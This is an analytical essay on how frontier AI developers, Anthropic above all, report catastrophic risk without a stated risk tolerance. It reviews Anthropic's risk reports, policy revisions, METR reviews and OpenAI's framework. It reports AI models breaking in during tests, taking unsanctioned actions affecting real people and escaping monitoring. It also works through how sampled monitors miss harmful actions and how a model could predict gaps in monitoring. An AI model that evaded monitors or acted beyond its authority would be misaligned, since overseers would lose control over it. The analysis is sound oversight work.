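A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses nearly the same severity figures but goes further. It would let the government block a model that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that evades its developer's control. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises its report. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had been promoting since June.

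Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided this didn't affect their independence. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then need to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release.

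TechSpot mocks the threshold for implying that 49 deaths would be fine, but a larger problem is that the reported terms include no probability. An evaluator could truthfully say that a model "could" cause a catastrophe whether they put the chance at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Evaluators would have to report almost every advanced model or apply a tolerance of their own without stating it, and the judge would face the same choice. The full draft may define the test more precisely, but nobody could calculate a developer's headroom from the reported terms.

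Still, the draft would let someone other than the developer decide that a risk is too high, which SB 53 doesn't. If its severity figures also included a probability and a time period, the draft would contain a risk tolerance set by law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding" but creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of it as an instruction to "police yourselves".

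The companies agreed to internal and external audits, and the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a limit on risk or a planned standard that would set one. Rules on internal controls would normally specify who checks a decision, what they record and whom they tell, and a company could meet them at almost any level of risk. An auditor could confirm that the right people had reviewed a release and that the board had seen their findings without judging whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe was acceptable.

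Auditors could check much more if the accord required each developer to declare a risk tolerance, even one of its own choosing. They could check whether the developer's risk estimate covered the same harm and period as the tolerance, whether the developer had followed its own rule for handling uncertainty, and whether either number had changed just before a release.

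## Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes an assessment of its catastrophic risks every three to six months. These risk reports are the closest existing equivalent to periodic headroom reports. They give a risk estimate for each threat, but the estimate is usually a word such as "low", and Anthropic doesn't state a tolerance to compare it with.

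### What the policy requires

The rules for these reports come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, with existential threats as an example, and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

Each risk report covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This scope is wider than the EU code's, which excludes models a company uses only internally. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

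The policy requires Anthropic to assess at least four threats:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19;
- misaligned AI that carries out sabotage and so makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

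For each threat, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits of its work justify that risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, much as an American insurer explains material changes in its Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA).

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop and release. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust need to approve it only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

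Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

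The policy doesn't set a rating at which Anthropic must stop. Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, but these depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other companies did.

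### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first tried this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The table shows how the rating has changed since.

| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
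|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed no significant danger at that level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for much more capable models. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", although it had risen.

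The June rating appeared in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The card's summary originally gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" to match the body of the text. Readers who noticed the mismatch had no number they could use to check which rating was correct.

The August report, published on the 14th, covers models up to 15 July. Model 2 is an internal model, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three test break-ins of its own. The Claude models involved had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent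 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. As in Larkfield's case, greater uncertainty can reduce headroom even if the central estimate stays the same.

The August rating did not account for every known incident. The UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the risk report. It released its analysis ten weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

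### Automated research

The August report rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. According to a news report on Webull, AI has made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company doesn't believe the pace has doubled. Anthropic's most concrete tests have also begun to saturate, so they no longer register improvements.

The policy's threshold concerns the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, AI developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic treats this as an early warning and is most worried about a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. In this example, the threshold is therefore about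 a factor of 12 below the bottom of that range, and this gap works like a safety margin.

Anthropic also measures how close its models are to replacing its researchers. In CoBench, an internal test, models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Model 2's gap of about 22 points is a published distance to a limit, but the limit is on capability, and a model could be dangerous below 85% or fairly safe above it.

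### Weapons safeguards

Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, filters that block help with biological weapons, had not covered one group of users for eleven months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers*, describes how a setting meant for internal use switched them off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody noticed.

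Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing.

After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". Any headroom it had published in February would have been too large, even if its analysts had reasoned correctly from what they knew. A small gap matters most when a safeguard is otherwise good. If a filter stops 99% of attackers, but 1% of attackers find a route where it is switched off, about 2% get through instead of 1%.

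For new weapons, Anthropic did give numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, a long critical review, quotes a 1–10% chance that each well-resourced group attempts to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The resulting estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. Those two figures follow from the ranges if there are ten such groups:

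- low end: 10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 a decade;
- high end: 10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 2%, or 1 in 50 a decade.

The high end is 400 times the low end. Against a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the headroom ratio would be 20 at the low end and 0.05 at the high end. The ranges also seem to describe the threat from all sources, so Anthropic would still have to estimate how much of it comes from Claude.

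### The August method

The most detailed analysis in Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* concerns misalignment. The report defines this risk as the total catastrophic harm expected, with safeguards in place, from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and Model 2. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

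Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately creating misalignment, for example by poisoning the training data, as low and sets it aside. For misalignment that arises by itself, it examines eight routes to catastrophe. Two involve undermining safety research, two helping future misaligned models, two escaping or hiding from Anthropic's control, and two undermining other AI developers or governments. Anthropic argues that examining these eight is sufficient.

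It then divides the risk from the eight routes into three types. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning it would affect a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning it would appear only in situations so specific that tests could miss them. The risk from each type is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

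The table shows what Anthropic puts into the formula.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The division shows what each part of the argument depends on. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so in the first row it relies on the harm being small and on catching it. In the second row it relies mainly on pervasive misalignment being unlikely, since a company that had overlooked it might not be able to contain it.

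But nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". Suppose two readers accept the second row and assume a 10% annual chance of catastrophe if the misalignment occurs and nothing stops it. One reads "very low" as 0.1% and "somewhat low" as 20%, which gives a risk of 0.1% × 10% × 20%, or 1 in 50,000 a year. The other reads them as 2% and 40%, which gives 1 in 1,250. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the first reader gets a headroom ratio of 5 and the second gets 0.125.

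One of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially harmful actions by its most common coding agents. A second filter removes most of the false alarms but, in two cases Mowshowitz cites, also removed most of the true ones. If a monitor samples a quarter of actions and the filter keeps half of the true alarms, a harmful action has a 12.5% chance of reaching a human reviewer. If a model tried ten times, the chance that at least one attempt would reach a reviewer is 1 − 0.875^10, or 74%, before counting Anthropic's other monitors. This assumes that the model can't tell which actions the monitor will skip, but Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

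### The claim about covert capabilities

Much of the August argument depends on its first claim, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could intentionally defeat Anthropic's testing and monitoring. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly in tests of disguising their actions, choosing when to misbehave, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing it down.

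The claim supports both the probabilities and the mitigation. If models can't hide severe misalignment, then Anthropic's failure to find any is good evidence that it is rare. And if a model that tried to cause harm had to make several attempts, monitors would probably catch one. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

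The first reader's numbers show how much this matters. If models lack covert capabilities, the risk from pervasive misalignment is 1 in 50,000 a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they have them, and that the probability of misalignment is then 2% and the fraction unmitigated is 80%. The risk in that case is 2% × 10% × 80%, or 1 in 625. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.00002 + 0.05 × 0.0016 = 0.000099,

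or about 1 in 10,000. The headroom ratio falls from 5 to almost exactly 1.

Averaging each factor separately would miss more than half of this risk, because the two factors rise together. The average probability of misalignment is 0.195% and the average fraction unmitigated is 23%, which give a risk of about 1 in 22,000 and a ratio of 2.2.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures weaken the evidence for the claim. If training rewards depend on a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic had meant to keep the reasoning from influencing rewards, but found that it had done so in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor.

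### What METR found

METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be very low, but nobody could rely on headroom calculated from an inadequately supported argument.

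METR published two versions of the review in May, one of the section as first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) expected similar revisions to the public report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, describes the August rating of "low" as unchanged, so Anthropic may have changed the earlier rating too.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's view of whether models have crossed the threshold, not METR's, helps determine whether outside review is required.

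Anthropic also has some control over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of the August misalignment section or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. For the automated-research review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

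### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the August report and was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered so many embarrassing failures. But the report left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk was low, because its arguments were weaker than expected.

One criticism is that Anthropic's risk ratings appear inconsistent. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but says its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low" for the total risk. This is hard to accept, because the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The mistake would be obvious if the ratings were numbers. Mowshowitz would be inclined to rate the risk "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined any of these words.

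Another criticism is that Anthropic chose the eight routes to catastrophe itself and then explained how it had dealt with each. Mowshowitz argues that this is little evidence about a route nobody thought of, just as a student who has seen the exam questions can't show much by answering them. The list also leaves out accidents, though a model that damaged its own training process while pursuing an ordinary task could do as much harm as a deliberate saboteur.

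Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice severe misalignment. Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins only when, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. However, when it later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that Anthropic can find visible misbehaviour when it looks, though not necessarily while it is happening. A search of transcripts might also miss a model that hid its intentions.

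### What a tolerance would add

Readers of Anthropic's risk reports know that misalignment risk rose between February and August, but not how close it came to a level the company would refuse to accept. The table shows three things the change could mean, using invented figures and an assumed tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| "Very low" in February | "Low" in August | Headroom ratio, February | Headroom ratio, August |
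|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

The published wording is consistent with all three cases. In the first, Anthropic could continue while watching the trend. In the second, it would have almost no margin left, and in the third, it would be over its limit.

A stated risk tolerance would also give the next change in Anthropic's risk rating a consequence. Without one, the policy wouldn't require any specific action if Anthropic rated misalignment risk "medium" in its next report, due by mid-February 2027. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the benefits still justified the risk.

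### The case for a judgement without a number

Anthropic has reasons for preferring a judgement to a numerical estimate. It says the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and its staff have no consensus on a figure. Judging that the benefits outweigh a "low" risk also avoids the appearance of measurement that a figure of 1 in 50,000 would give, and it takes the benefits into account directly.

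Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. A limit it expected to abandon under pressure would mislead the public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow, but notes that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

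The point about evidence applies to the risk estimate more than to the tolerance. Anthropic doesn't need data on AI catastrophes to say how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. It can also publish a very wide range without hiding the uncertainty, as it did in its August figures on new weapons. The point about competition is stronger, but it only counts against promising to stop at a limit. Anthropic could still publish a tolerance, report how far its risk estimate is from it, and explain any decision to proceed when the estimate exceeds it.

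A risk-benefit judgement also implies a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose Anthropic believes that its safety research and its influence on other companies reduce the annual chance of a catastrophe elsewhere by 1 in 5,000. If that were the only benefit, its work would be justified as long as its own systems added less than that to the annual chance of a catastrophe. Publishing the figure would let readers dispute it. The August report instead lists benefits such as the delayed release of Mythos Preview, support for California's SB 53 and research on alignment, and concludes that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but points out that the company can't be objective about its own value.

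### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly reported risks model by model. OpenAI publishes a system card with each major release. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it judges whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cyber attacks, and which safeguards the model therefore needs. Google DeepMind has published similar assessments with its Gemini models, using "critical capability levels". Readers can learn from these documents whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but not how much risk the whole company is running. Reporting only at release can also leave out models kept for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

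METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to assessing the companies on the same terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating outside their developers' control. METR assessed all four over the same month, from 16 February to 16 March. If an outside assessor did this regularly and each company declared a tolerance for the same harm, readers could compare the companies' headroom directly.

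## How developers have changed their own risk limits

Anthropic used to state a limit on its overall risk in words, but it no longer does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped this promise in February 2026. OpenAI narrowed its rules in 2025 and began rewriting them in August 2026, as one of its models was reaching the highest danger level in those rules.

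These changes alone don't show bad faith. Both companies wrote their first rules in 2023, before any model had the abilities those rules were meant to cover, and several later changes made the rules stricter. But a developer that can raise its own limit can report more headroom without reducing its risk.

### Anthropic's promise to keep risk acceptable

Anthropic never gave a number for "acceptable" risk, so nobody could have calculated headroom from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version set capability thresholds, each of which required a set of safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

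| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Keep it below acceptable levels, or don't train or deploy | Report it and explain why the benefits justify it |
| Protection against theft by states | Required if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress |
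| Advanced weapons | AI substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | AI replaces the rare experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons |

Most of these changes date from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to add stronger ones before going further. Its main reason was the collective action problem that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

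A second reason, GovAI reports, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in a blog post. According to GovAI, he argues that the highest levels of security aren't currently possible and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely.

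Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked, because it had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. According to GovAI, the 2026 change moved Anthropic's default from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

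GovAI researchers disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused under the old version, and that using its exception would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that admits to high risk while the company carries on won't have the same effect. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promise but not the risk reports that came with it.

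Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports Anthropic's claim that it takes the risk seriously. But outsiders can't predict a voluntary pause, and they have no grounds to complain if it doesn't happen, as they would if Anthropic's published limit required it.

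### Changes to thresholds and margins

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed the threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Under version 2.2, reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

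Although the timing looks convenient, Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 on the same day as its statement. It had promised such a report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Readers therefore probably got much of the analysis that the old threshold would have required, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic has since revised the replacement threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In version 3.1 it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4 it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace and AI tools doubled it again, the threshold wouldn't be met because the overall pace wouldn't have changed. Anthropic excluded these cases because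 it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that. The weakness of this rule is that the pace could double as soon as the shortage ended.

This revision narrowed the threshold, yet four months later Anthropic said it had met the new one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing. In August, Anthropic had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, only 1.5% below 2. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on its current models. If Anthropic had revised the definition only to avoid meeting the threshold, it would have had little reason to say this.

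The declaration may have less effect than it seems to, because the rule on outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic said in a system card that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't crossed it, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Some revisions are stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for new weapons applied to AI that could "significantly help" a team build a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the AI must be able to replace scarce experts rather than just help. The new threshold is easier to reach only if a model can replace experts on the less destructive weapon before it can significantly help with the more destructive one.

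Anthropic has also removed a safety margin. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training, between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and it replaced the requirement with informal estimates of how much further models might improve. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence, and that frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests. Both points are reasonable, since a margin that nobody can measure offers little protection, but Anthropic resolved each breach by relaxing the rule.

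### Absolute and marginal risk as standards

Anthropic still reports absolute risk, but it can now justify going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. If it relies on this argument and judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it must publicly describe its rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

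The case for using marginal risk is that it measures how much a company's decision would change the total risk. Suppose criminals can already download a model that gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a new model would raise this to 1.1 in 1,000. Withholding the new model would avoid only the added 0.1 in 1,000. If the company's safety research reduces the risk from other developers by more than that, and the company must stay in business to do the research, withholding the model could make the public less safe.

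A limit on marginal risk, however, can leave a danger out of every company's report. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either model alone would give criminals the 1 in 1,000 chance. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because if it withdrew its model, criminals would use the other one. The public still faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. Using a fixed baseline from before either model existed would avoid this.

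Marginal risk is also a better measure for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one capable model, so a second adds little risk. But if two companies each have a model that might escape their control, either model could cause a catastrophe, and the two risks add up. A developer therefore shouldn't discount its own risk of losing control just because a rival is taking a similar risk.

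Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. A headroom report could do this by comparing absolute risk with the tolerance and listing marginal risk separately, as a reason for going ahead despite a breach.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI added a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

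These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to match a rival, but OpenAI would decide whether they were met, including whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI narrowed the framework's scope in the same revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises it for covering only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it regarded as a reversible problem, and Mowshowitz doubts that it will stay reversible. OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. That change matters less because every new model would have reached at least the lowest level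 anyway.

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that OpenAI no longer treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of risk, and instead planned to revise the framework once a new threat became known. Mowshowitz argues that this defeats the purpose of the category, which was to allow for threats before anyone had identified them. Larkfield could make a similar change by deleting its allowance for a flawed safety argument, which would raise its headroom ratio by the mean from 0.3 to 0.7.

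In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company found that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. These events led it to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it said it had first published in 2023, well before models approached this level of capability. In 2025, AI Lab Watch had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out what its top threshold required while preparing a model that might already have reached it.

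The changes that followed mostly made the rules stricter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it increases computing costs by about 20%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Mowshowitz wanted the framework to allow for this kind of surprise.

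On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, the first to do so. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. These rules concern safeguards and evidence, and do not appear to specify what probability of harm OpenAI would accept.

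### How headroom can grow while risk doesn't fall

Larkfield, the invented developer, shows how much a change of wording can matter. Its tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an incident that kills at least 1,000 people, and its mean estimate is 1.4 in 10,000, which gives a headroom ratio of 0.7. Raising the limit to 1 in 1,000 would raise the ratio to 7, but the change would be obvious. The changes in the table reword the tolerance but keep the figure "1 in 10,000". The last column gives the limit Larkfield would have to adopt in place of 1 in 10,000 to keep the ratio at 0.7.

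| Change | Gain in headroom | New ratio | Limit that would keep the ratio at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the limit to each of five models | 5-fold | 3.5 | 1 in 50,000 a year per model |
| Apply it to each quarter | 4-fold | 2.8 | 1 in 40,000 a quarter |
| Count only incidents with at least a million deaths | 32-fold | 22 | 1 in 320,000 a year |
| Count only a 10% marginal share | 10-fold | 7 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
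| Compare the median instead of the mean | 14-fold | 10 | 1 in 142,000 a year |
| Leave out loss of control | 2.5-fold | 1.8 | 1 in 25,000 a year |

Every change puts Larkfield within its limit without making a catastrophe less likely, and all but the last also satisfy its safety margin of 2.

In the first row, each of the five models has a risk of 0.28 in 10,000, assuming they contribute equally. Larkfield could gain even more by splitting one model into two products. Four quarters at the quarterly limit would add up to about 4 in 10,000 a year.

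The gain from raising the severity depends on how much rarer deadlier disasters are. The table assumes that frequency falls with the square root of severity, so that incidents with at least 100 times as many deaths are a tenth as common. A thousandfold increase in severity divides the frequency by √1,000, or about 32. If frequency were instead inversely proportional to severity, the gain would be a thousandfold. Analysts have almost no data on AI disasters of either size, so Larkfield couldn't show which assumption was right.

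The marginal share is based on the assumption that criminals could get 90% of the same help elsewhere. This discount covers the whole risk, including loss of control, to which it isn't relevant. In the last row, loss of control is assumed to make up 60% of the mean, so leaving it out reduces the estimate to 0.57 in 10,000. A developer might defend the omission by saying that it has no good model of loss of control, but that would make the risk uncertain rather than small.

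Small changes to a limit can also combine into a large one. If Larkfield applied its limit separately to each model in each quarter, its ratio would rise 20-fold, from 0.7 to 14. Both changes would seem administrative, since the company already approves models one at a time and reports every quarter.

### What each remedy would catch

A regulator could prevent all six changes by setting the limit itself, provided it specified the severity, period, scope, kind of risk and summary figure. If it only limited the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, Larkfield could still apply that limit per quarter. A common limit would also answer the main argument for loosening limits, because rivals would have to meet it too, at least within the regulator's jurisdiction. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

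Both companies now call for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation requiring risk assessment, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These would restrict how fast AI improves rather than the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help ensure that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

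A regulator's limit wouldn't stop Larkfield from producing a lower risk estimate, and the regulator might be slow to correct a bad limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still relies on reactor safety goals from 1986.

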